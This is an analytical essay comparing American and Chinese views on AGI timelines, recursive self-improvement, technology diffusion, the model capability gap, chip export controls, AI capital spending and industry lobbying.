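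A more direct comparison suggests the opposite. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers with papers at two leading conferences when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had studied as undergraduates in Asia gave a 50% chance of this happening within about 30 years, compared with about 74 years for those who had done so in North America. The survey took place in 2016, and many of the researchers who had studied in Asia may have been working abroad, but the results don't suggest that scepticism about AGI is a Chinese tradition.

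Survey forecasts of when AGI will arrive are also unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. When the 2023 survey asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the median date was 2116. A gap of ten or twenty years between two countries' forecasts could easily come from how the question was worded.

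### The results of 2026

The past year's test results have weakened the case for doubting that AI would progress quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most that METR's tests can measure reliably. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was three and a half minutes. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a Capabilities Index. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is fast but steady, without the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would cause.

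Neither measure does much to refute Zhu or Zhang Bo, because both measures mainly test work done on a computer, and a model that can program for two days may still be unable to do physical tasks such as clearing a table.

Forecasters still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), reported a median of 2050 from its expert panel, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Its demanding definition required AI to outdo a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. Even so, a Chinese planner who expects AGI around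 2050 is close to the median of that expert panel.

### Chinese laboratories take up self-improvement

Chinese researchers have moved closer this year to the American theory of how AGI will arrive. At first they did much of the work without calling it recursive self-improvement. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in September 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian points out that neither used the term.

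MiniMax was bolder about its next model, M2.7, which it said had helped develop itself. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the company claimed that the model handled 30% to 50% of a research team's workflow. In one experiment, the model changed and tested code by itself for more than 100 rounds and improved results on internal tests by 30%. These are MiniMax's own figures, and its researchers still made the critical decisions.

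By June, Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026). In mid-September, a group of Chinese researchers from institutions including ByteDance, Tsinghua and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a road map called "The Last AI Built by Humans". The group had 35 members, according to *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (The Rundown AI, 2026).

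CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* summarises the stages. At first, an AI only carries out improvements that engineers designed. It then begins to choose its own improvements, and later decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after release. In the last stage, it keeps refining how it improves. Every gain has to last and pass to the next system, so a chatbot correcting an answer does not count.

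The researchers gave no timetable, but they considered the path fairly clear in software and much harder in robotics. This is a problem for anyone who thinks AGI has to come through robots. If the researchers are right, the software route, which American companies favour, will become workable first.

That same month, Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising on its next models and a "fully self-training system", CNA reported. Its co-founder Tang Jie has since called recursive self-improvement a critical pathway to AGI, while warning of its limits and risks (Li, 2026, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*). Leiphone's *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, from late October, described more modest practice in Chinese laboratories, which were automating the machinery for building AI but did not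 dare let AI alter a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

Researchers in companies and universities have therefore changed their views about the route to AGI, though they still avoid predicting dates. A similar change in government is harder to find. The clearest sign is *Qiushi*'s November warning about an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), which may be only the journal's view. If doubt about timing is holding Beijing back, central policy should start to change as these researchers persuade officials. If officials came to expect self-improving AI soon but still set targets only for adoption, their policy would need a different explanation.

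### Americans have the same doubts

The main objection is that many American experts are just as doubtful, yet Washington behaves differently. Chan himself mentions Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy, prominent AI researchers who reject the shortest timelines. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hannas and Chang work, describes specialists who think that improving statistical models will never produce human-level intelligence. Even in the White House, Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the idea of a rapid take-off.

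The best reply is that a government acts on the views of the people it listens to, whatever most experts think. Biden had advisers, such as Buchanan, who expected AGI within a few years, and his administration kept tightening the chip controls. Under Trump, people who doubted that AGI would come soon gained influence, and the president let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. American policy loosened when the people near the president expected AGI later, which fits this explanation.

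A Brookings commentary on the H200 decision made the same connection. It argued that the critics' fears depended on superintelligence being imminent, and that without a clear path to it, strict controls might achieve little while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It also claimed that AI progress had plateaued. The results of 2026 contradict that claim, but a government that believes it can still follow the same reasoning about policy.

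Chinese officials probably hear less about imminent AGI than Biden's officials did. Tse says that China's technology and policy communities are closely intertwined, and few of the engineers in them talk publicly about AGI arriving soon. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside the leadership knows what its advisers say in private. Trump also had other reasons to allow the sales, including the government's share of the proceeds.

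Doubt about timing doesn't settle what a government should do, either. If Chinese leaders saw a 10% chance of AGI by 2030 and believed that the first country to build it would dominate permanently, they would have good reason to start a crash programme, just as governments prepare for wars they think unlikely. Leaders who did not start one would have to consider the chance negligible, lack the means to act on it, or believe that China could safely come second.

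## The explanation that Beijing sees AI as a general-purpose technology nobody wins

A country can accept coming second in AI if the technology's benefits come mainly from diffusion and latecomers can catch up. Chan attributes both views to China. He writes that Chinese policymakers treat AI as a general-purpose technology and don't see it as a rupture in human history. He also sees a view in China that even if the United States reached AGI first, China could quickly catch up and perhaps overtake it.

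The two views depend on each other. If China couldn't match the best models, its factories would have only poor ones to adopt. And if AI made its owner rich or powerful as soon as it worked, getting it a few months late could be a disaster, however well a country used it afterwards.

### How diffusion shifts power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the diffusion of technology affects rivalry between states. According to an older theory, a country rises by dominating the new industries of its day. Its firms invent the key products and make the country powerful by earning monopoly profits until others catch up.

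Ding thinks the advantage arises later than this theory predicts, and in a different place. Once industries have reorganised around a general-purpose technology, productivity rises a little in many of them. Over decades these gains add up to a larger economy, which can pay for a larger military. The country with the most ordinary engineers who know how to use the technology gains the most, even if the best inventors live elsewhere.

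Ding's account of America's rise before the First World War shows how this works. Germany dominated chemicals, especially synthetic dyes, and had much of the world's best science, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools that cut metal so accurately that parts became interchangeable. Manufacturers used similar tools to make guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars, so mechanics could take their skills from one industry to the next. American colleges and technical schools trained large numbers of these mechanics. American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries usually credited with America's rise.

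Under the theory, a country can still win. America won by a large margin, and for a long time, because it used the machinery more widely than its rivals did. Ding's evidence also comes from only three industrial revolutions, none of which involved a technology that could invent its own successor.

Ding does not expect China to win at diffusion either. He argued in an interview with The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* describes a 2023 paper in which he found China much weaker at diffusion than people usually assume. A Chinese planner who agreed with him would have good reason to push adoption as hard as Beijing now does, so AI+ may be as much an attempt to fix a weakness as a bet on a strength.

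### From Internet+ to AI+

China has run a programme like AI+ before. In March 2015 Premier Li Keqiang announced Internet+, a plan to bring the internet into the rest of the economy. The State Council's guidance that July listed 11 areas, including manufacturing, farming, finance, transport and public services. AI was also on the list, as a technology the internet would help develop. The AI+ initiative of 2025 has the same structure, with six areas and targets for adoption.

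Chan sees the two programmes as part of a longer pattern in which Beijing tries to transform industry with a technology used across the economy. Officials have called successive versions of this "informatization", "digitization" and "intelligentization". He points out that nobody "won" the internet and that what mattered was who could make the most of it over the long run.

Many Americans would disagree. Their companies came to dominate search, social media and online advertising in most of the world, and their intelligence agencies benefited because so much of the world's internet traffic passed through the United States. But China built its own giants in shopping, payments and messaging, partly by blocking foreign competitors. An official in Beijing may well conclude that a late start does little harm to a country with a huge home market.

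The internet is a weaker comparison for AI when it comes to access. Anyone could use the internet's basic technical rules without permission, whereas the best American models are closed and Washington restricts the chips that run them. Chinese developers have partly made up for this by releasing open-weight models. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026), these models speed up the low-cost use of AI in factories, logistics networks and robots.

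CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains the economic reasoning. Models adapted to particular commercial needs should bring benefits sooner than the most advanced models, so China could become much more productive even while its best models and chips lagged. Those gains could then pay for better models.

### Who uses AI more

The adoption figures do not show that China is ahead, and they measure different things. CSIS compares three surveys. In July 2024, SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones, although a slightly larger share of American ones had fully implemented it. A March 2025 McKinsey survey found almost equal use, at 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In November 2025, Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated that 15.4% of China's working-age population used AI, compared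 with 26.3% of America's.

These results need not conflict. An organisation can count as a user even if only one department has a chatbot, whereas Microsoft estimated the share of individuals who use AI. CSIS calculates that Microsoft's percentages imply about 150 million Chinese users and 58 million American ones. Those totals matter to a company selling subscriptions, but the percentages better show how far AI has spread through each economy, and America's is higher.

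China had about 2 million industrial robots working in its factories in 2024, while the United States had fewer than 400,000. Most factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so these figures are better evidence of where China could use AI than of where it already does. But Chinese companies have been relatively slow to move to cloud computing, which makes it harder to spread new software and keep it up to date.

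Companies also use AI built in other countries. The American company Airbnb, for example, runs a customer-service system that relies partly on Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This fits the idea that it matters little who builds a technology, as long as everyone can get it.

None of these surveys measures whether AI has made anyone more productive. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, put AI's effect on GDP so far at under 1%. He thought companies could get 10 or even 100 times the return from today's models by deploying them better. These figures are an engineer's impressions, not measurements, but an official who shared his view would put more money into adoption than into the next model.

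### "Once a technical path is validated"

Yao was speaking at AGI-Next, the January 2026 summit at Tsinghua University, where he also argued that China can catch up. In Chan's translation, he said history showed that "once a technical path is validated", Chinese teams can quickly replicate it and even do better in some areas, citing electric vehicles and manufacturing. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist known for his work on training AI without pooling private data, argued similarly that the internet began in America but China soon led in consumer applications such as WeChat, and that AI is likewise a tool.

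Yao's full remarks are less comforting than that quotation. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said that Chinese teams can work out a method within months once somebody has proved it possible, as with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. But he said China lacks people willing to bet on unproven methods, such as ways for a model to keep learning after its release. He thought OpenAI was the company most likely to lead the next big change in approach. To take the lead, China would need better chipmaking equipment, business customers more willing to pay, and a greater appetite for risk.

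He also gave a commercial reason to worry about being second. If a well-paid engineer has ten tasks a day, and the best model gets nine right while a cheaper one gets five, the time spent finding and fixing the mistakes can cost more than the cheaper model saves. Businesses will therefore pay only for the best model, and Yao expected the gap between the best and the rest to keep widening in that market. If so, a country always six months behind could have many users but miss much of the profit.

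Tang Jie of Zhipu was more pessimistic, saying that the gap with the United States might be growing because the most important American models are closed and China's success in open models makes its developers overconfident. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) also reported that the speakers warned about the gap with the best American models.

These are company scientists and academics, not officials. The government gets advice from people like them, so their confidence that China can follow quickly makes it more plausible that Beijing believes the same. But they did not claim that coming second would be harmless.

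### How far behind China is

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models between four months and a year behind the American ones. Epoch AI reports that American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its Capabilities Index since 2023. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

In May 2026, Epoch estimated how far open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese, trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November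 (153.5).

The gap had been three months in Epoch's earlier estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025, so by this measure open models have fallen slightly further behind.

Epoch thinks its estimate of four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because developers tune them to the public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's estimate, the gap would be closer to eight months. The post adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often rent Chinese models from outside providers, whose versions may be worse than the originals.

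The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models are catching up with closed models on cyber tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI also ran longer tests on simulated company networks, one of which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these tests as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025.

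The Chinese models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. Diffusion is meant to work through companies adopting AI when it is worth the money, and a company that can tolerate a delay may find these models a bargain.

But AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Early signs are mixed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart in which Moonshot's next model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the American leaders at attacking software. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven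 months, with Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 the best of the open models.

One popular figure makes China look closer to the US than it is. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. The Next Web (2026) gives the underlying scores, 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for ByteDance's best model on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means winning about 56 votes in 100. Voters may also see little difference between two models' answers to everyday questions even when one model is much better at a programming task that takes a week.

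Some of China's ability to keep up may depend on American models. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Brookings notes that Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, but thinks this explains only part of their success. The laboratories have also published real advances of their own, it says. Still, a laboratory can only distil a model it can query, so Chinese developers could not distil the best American systems if the companies kept them to themselves.

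### How a lead of months could become decisive

One argument against the relaxed view is that AI, unlike electricity, could design better versions of itself. With this recursive self-improvement, the country with the best AI would also have the best AI researchers, and it could run as many copies of them as its chips allow.

The leader could also keep its newest model for research instead of selling it. Competitors would then have nothing to test, copy or distil, so the fast follower would lose its usual advantage of learning from a finished product. The leader might also acquire cyber weapons that could disable its rival's data centres, or military technology that the rival could not counter. If it used them before the rival caught up, its lead could become permanent. According to ChinaTalk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes that if America speeds up and reaches AGI first, it could lead a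 "unipolar world".

To see what the argument depends on, suppose two countries follow the same path, but one starts six months before the other. Each begins with a score of 100 for its ability to do AI research. In the steady case, a country gains 50 points a year. In the accelerating case, it starts at the same speed, but its growth rate rises in proportion to its score, from 50% a year at 100 points to 100% at 200 and 200% at 400. A country's score *t* months after it starts is 100 + 50*t*/12 in the steady case and 2,400/(24 − *t*) in the accelerating one. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe China or the United States.

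| Months since the leader started | Steady: leader | Steady: follower | Steady: gap | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: follower | Accelerating: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 125 | 100 | 25 | 133 | 100 | 33 |
| 12 | 150 | 125 | 25 | 200 | 133 | 67 |
| 18 | 175 | 150 | 25 | 400 | 200 | 200 |
| 21 | 188 | 163 | 25 | 800 | 267 | 533 |

The gap stays at 25 points in the steady case but widens in the accelerating case, where the leader is three times as capable as the follower after 21 months. In both cases, though, the follower reaches every score exactly six months after the leader.

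The gap can also close. In the steady case, a follower that learned from the leader's work and gained 75 points a year would draw level after 12 months. It would then have nothing left to copy, which is the difficulty Yao described. In the accelerating case, the formula would give the leader an infinite score after 24 months, so something has to stop the acceleration sooner, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. If progress stops at 800, the leader gets there in month 21 and the follower in month 27, closing the gap. The lead would be decisive only if the leader could do something irreversible to its rival in those six months.

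Six months is little time to overcome a country with nuclear weapons, and the leader would have to be sure of its advantage before acting. Secrets also leak, and researchers change jobs, as Yao did when he left OpenAI for Tencent. But the leader could still do a lot of damage to computer networks in six months, and a government that thought this even slightly likely would not find a short lag very reassuring.

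The example also shows why estimates of the gap in months can't settle the argument, since the lag would stay at four to seven months in either case. It is more useful to know whether the frontier itself is speeding up. The best score on Epoch's index has so far risen at a constant pace, which looks like the steady case. This supports the relaxed view only moderately, because equal steps on an index of test scores need not be equal steps in the ability to do research. The index also can't include models that companies keep to themselves, where acceleration would probably show up first.

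### Does Beijing think coming second is safe?

At an event in Washington in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why America's lead in AI hadn't already done more damage to relations with China. He said that if he were Xi and heard American laboratories' claims about transforming the economy, he would find that lead "nearly intolerable". *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the panel largely left the question unanswered, and takes this as a sign of how differently the two capitals think about AI. Xi might not believe the laboratories, he might expect China to catch up, or he might be alarmed but see no benefit in showing it.

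Beijing promotes open models, which is some evidence that its leaders do not expect a decisive lead. Chan argues that a government racing to AGI would want its companies to keep their best models closed. But a company that is behind has commercial reasons to give its models away, and a country loses little by publishing something its rival surpassed six months ago. A better test would come if a Chinese company built the best model in the world and Beijing had to decide whether to let it publish the weights.

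The State Council's 2017 AI plan seems to contradict this explanation. One of its aims is 先发优势 ("first-mover advantage"), which a government would be unlikely to seek if it thought it made no difference who developed AI first.

However, the phrase had an established meaning in Chinese economic policy. Its opposite, 后发优势 ("latecomer's advantage"), is economists' term for a poorer country's ability to grow quickly by borrowing technology that others have already paid to develop. In 2015, two years before the AI plan, the Party leadership called for growth that relied more on innovation and on 先发优势. They wanted China to invent things in every field instead of depending on imitation. A first mover gets valuable patents, technical standards, skilled workers and customers, but a competitor can win these away, as Chinese carmakers have done to several foreign ones.

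The same plan makes open source one of its four basic principles and encourages companies, universities and users to share what they create. Officials who expected whichever country came first to dominate permanently would not have told their researchers to share so freely. The phrase does count against any suggestion that Beijing is content to be a fast follower, since in 2017 it wanted China to move beyond following.

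## The explanation from chips, money and domestic politics

Another possible answer to Chan's puzzle is that each government's view of AGI follows from its circumstances. The United States has kept the best AI chips from Chinese companies since October 2022. China has few advanced chips and a weak economy, so its leaders value AI that makes factories and offices more productive. America's largest companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in increasingly capable AI, and they have good reasons to describe their work as a race with China.

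### What a shortage of chips changes

Developers train a large model by linking thousands of chips, which work on the same calculation for weeks and constantly exchange results. Slower chips can do the job, but the developer needs more of them, more electricity and better connections, and one failed part can hold up the rest. Running a finished model, called inference, is easier because a small group of chips can answer each request separately. A country short of the best chips will therefore struggle more to train new models than to use the ones it has.

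Tencent's executives drew this distinction between inference and training in November 2026, days after the Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The company said it could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, but its president, Martin Lau, said training the next version of its Hunyuan model would now take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he added (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

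The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas American companies train models on clusters of 100,000 or more. Renting from several small sites may not get around the limit, because it also applies to linked data centres that share work, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, which suggests that officials mainly wanted to slow the development of AI.

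The natural response to the controls is to train models more efficiently, because a method that needs a tenth of the computing power helps a developer as much as having ten times as many chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with earlier American rules. Chan said on Brookings' podcast that the controls are slowing Chinese laboratories but have also pushed China to link Huawei's weaker chips into larger clusters, improve its software and build its own chip industry.

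*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the best statistical evidence that the controls changed Chinese research. After October 2022, Chinese researchers focused relatively more on compressing models, running them efficiently and adapting them without retraining the whole model. Jin and colleagues also counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of a software project so they can build on it. Around major American policy decisions, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China, compared with 0.012 for American ones.

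These are correlations, and Chinese programmers may also have been reacting to ChatGPT, which came out less than two months after the first controls. Jin and colleagues also note that both governments were promoting open-source AI before the controls tightened. The controls probably strengthened China's existing interest in cheap, open models.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI argues in Transformer that it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling, because they have fewer chips and less capital. She says diffusion suits a country with strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers.

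### How much each side spends

The best public measure for comparing the two countries is companies' reported capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. The measure is imperfect. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, for example, and a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia may record the rent elsewhere in its accounts. None of the companies says how much it spends on AGI.

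The credit-rating agency Moody's counted about $65 billion of capital spending by China's leading technology companies in 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). Four American companies spent almost four times as much in the first nine months of that year, according to the Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the same four companies' forecasts for 2026.

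| Companies | Period | Capex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading Chinese technology companies | 2025 | About $65 billion | Moody's, in Caixin Global |
| Leading Chinese technology companies | 2026 (forecast) | $140–165 billion | Moody's, in Caixin Global |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | January–September 2025 | $257 billion | *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | January–September 2026 | $497 billion | *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar!* |
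| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 2026 (company forecasts) | $720–740 billion | Fitzgerald |
| Six largest US cloud companies | 2026 (forecast) | Over $785 billion | Moody's, in Caixin Global |

By Moody's figures, the American companies will spend about five times as much as the Chinese ones this year. Totals for the same companies differ slightly between sources. Fitzgerald puts the four American firms' spending at over $515 billion by the end of September, perhaps because he includes some leased equipment.

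The Chinese total depends heavily on ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok. ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double its 2025 spending, according to Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). Tencent's spending has also jumped, to 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

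The difference in data-centre capacity is smaller. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* cites International Energy Agency figures of 52 gigawatts for the United States and 28 for China at the end of 2025. China builds more cheaply, and a gigawatt can power old chips as well as new ones. So China has plenty of data-centre capacity for running AI but fewer of the chips that laboratories want for training.

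### What Beijing needs from AI

China's leaders have urgent economic problems that AGI wouldn't solve, since no one knows when it will arrive. Property has been in a long slump and consumers are reluctant to spend. The official urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached 21.3% in June 2023. The government then stopped publishing the figure for several months and resumed with a measure that leaves out students.

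According to Just Security, during and just after the pandemic Beijing cared most about making technology serve the Party's ideology, and its crackdown on technology companies drove investors away. Beijing later relaxed some of its restrictions to revive growth and venture capital, and turned to spreading AI through the "real economy" of factories, farms and hospitals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

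The desire for growth explains the interest in AI+ better than concern about unemployment does. A government worried about jobless graduates might hesitate to put AI agents in every office, which is close to the goal of AI+. Officials may hope that new industries will employ more people than the agents replace, or they may care more about productivity than jobs.

The Party's wish for control could make it wary of AGI. Officials check that chatbots conform to "core socialist values" before companies release them, so the Party would probably not want a private company to own a machine more capable than its own officials. AI that inspects car parts presents no such problem. But the same wish for control could instead persuade the Party to build AGI itself before anyone else did.

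### How China became an argument in Washington

Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". China's 2017 national AI plan contained no such project.

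Other companies made similar arguments for their own purposes. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he told them that restricting work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts. In 2024 a website backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay about the race to AGI. He then started a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres and now manages over $1.5 billion.

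OpenAI (2025) made the case most fully in its March submission to the White House's science office, which was preparing the AI Action Plan. The company wrote that America was approaching AGI "with a Chinese Communist Party (CCP) determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan has the same target date, but in OpenAI's sentence it reads like a deadline in a race to build AGI.

OpenAI cited competition with China to support each of its main requests. It wanted relief from state AI laws, arguing that the burden on American companies could benefit Chinese ones. It wanted the right to train on copyrighted works, arguing that Chinese developers would use them anyway and that without this right "the race for AI is effectively over". It also asked for help with power lines and data centres, faster government adoption of AI, and export rules that would spread American systems abroad.

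Some of these requests predate the Chinese threat that OpenAI cited. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta used the rise of DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. Fortune (2025) contrasts OpenAI's request for protection from state laws with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation.

The final Action Plan did discourage state regulation. But Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, almost two months before OpenAI wrote to him, so the company was supplying arguments to an administration that already wanted to deregulate. Politicians in both parties also found those arguments useful. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Republican Ted Cruz said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China".

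Companies disagreed about what winning required. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China couldn't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Industry lobbying therefore helps explain why Washington talks about a race, but not why the Biden administration restricted chip exports over Nvidia's objections.

Much of the research behind this history comes from one group. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The lobbying is well documented, but it is harder to prove that lobbying created the belief, since some officials, such as Matheny,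 had worried about advanced AI long before they entered government.

### Why the spending needs a big promise

OpenAI's submission also claims that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this formula, if one step up in intelligence costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion and the one after that $100 billion. Such spending pays only if each step is worth at least ten times as much as the last, which is why a company might need investors to expect AGI.

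OpenAI says it believes the value rises even faster than that. AGI makes the claim easier to accept, because a company could charge close to a salary for a system that does a whole job, but only a modest subscription for one that helps with emails. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that such expectations, together with fear of China, are used to justify projects like Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan that OpenAI and its partners announced with Trump's support.

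The largest companies used to pay for their data centres from profits. But in their most recent quarter, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more on property and equipment than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only Microsoft's operations brought in enough to cover its spending. The others have to use savings or persuade lenders and shareholders that the revenue will come.

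Investors have become harder to persuade. The leading technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after reporting third-quarter results, according to the Financial Times, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. In a November survey reported by PYMNTS, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. A chief executive who said publicly that AGI was thirty years away would make it harder for the company to sell its next bonds.

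But not all of this spending depends on AGI. Amazon's cloud business grew 37% in its latest quarter, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*, and its customers are paying for systems that exist now. Chinese companies are taking similar risks. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* reports that Tencent and Google each put roughly 40% of their quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure, and that both spent more cash than they took in. If heavy investment alone led a government to believe in a race to AGI, we would expect Beijing to be starting to believe in one.

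### The companies' defence

American AI companies can reply that they talk about AGI because they expect to build it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that the leaders of the most influential companies publicly say they expect AGI or something like it soon. Altman and Amodei both argue that a democratic future depends on democracies developing it before authoritarian states do. If they are right about AGI, warning the government was responsible, and the warning would have served their interests whether or not they were sincere.

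The laboratories' history supports the view that they are sincere about AGI. Edelman said on Brookings' podcast that the founding documents of some laboratories state their purpose as developing AGI or making sure that someone develops it safely. OpenAI was pursuing AGI for years before it had a popular product to protect. The companies' spending is also better evidence of sincerity than their speeches, since they would be unlikely to build $200 billion of data centres in a year just to win an argument about copyright.

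The defence is much weaker on China. A researcher at OpenAI may know better than anyone in Washington how fast models are improving, but has no special knowledge of what the Politburo wants. Altman could have been sincere about AGI in 2017 and still wrong about a Chinese Manhattan Project. The defence also hardly applies to companies that cited China to justify facial recognition or social media, which had nothing to do with AGI.

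### Who gets heard

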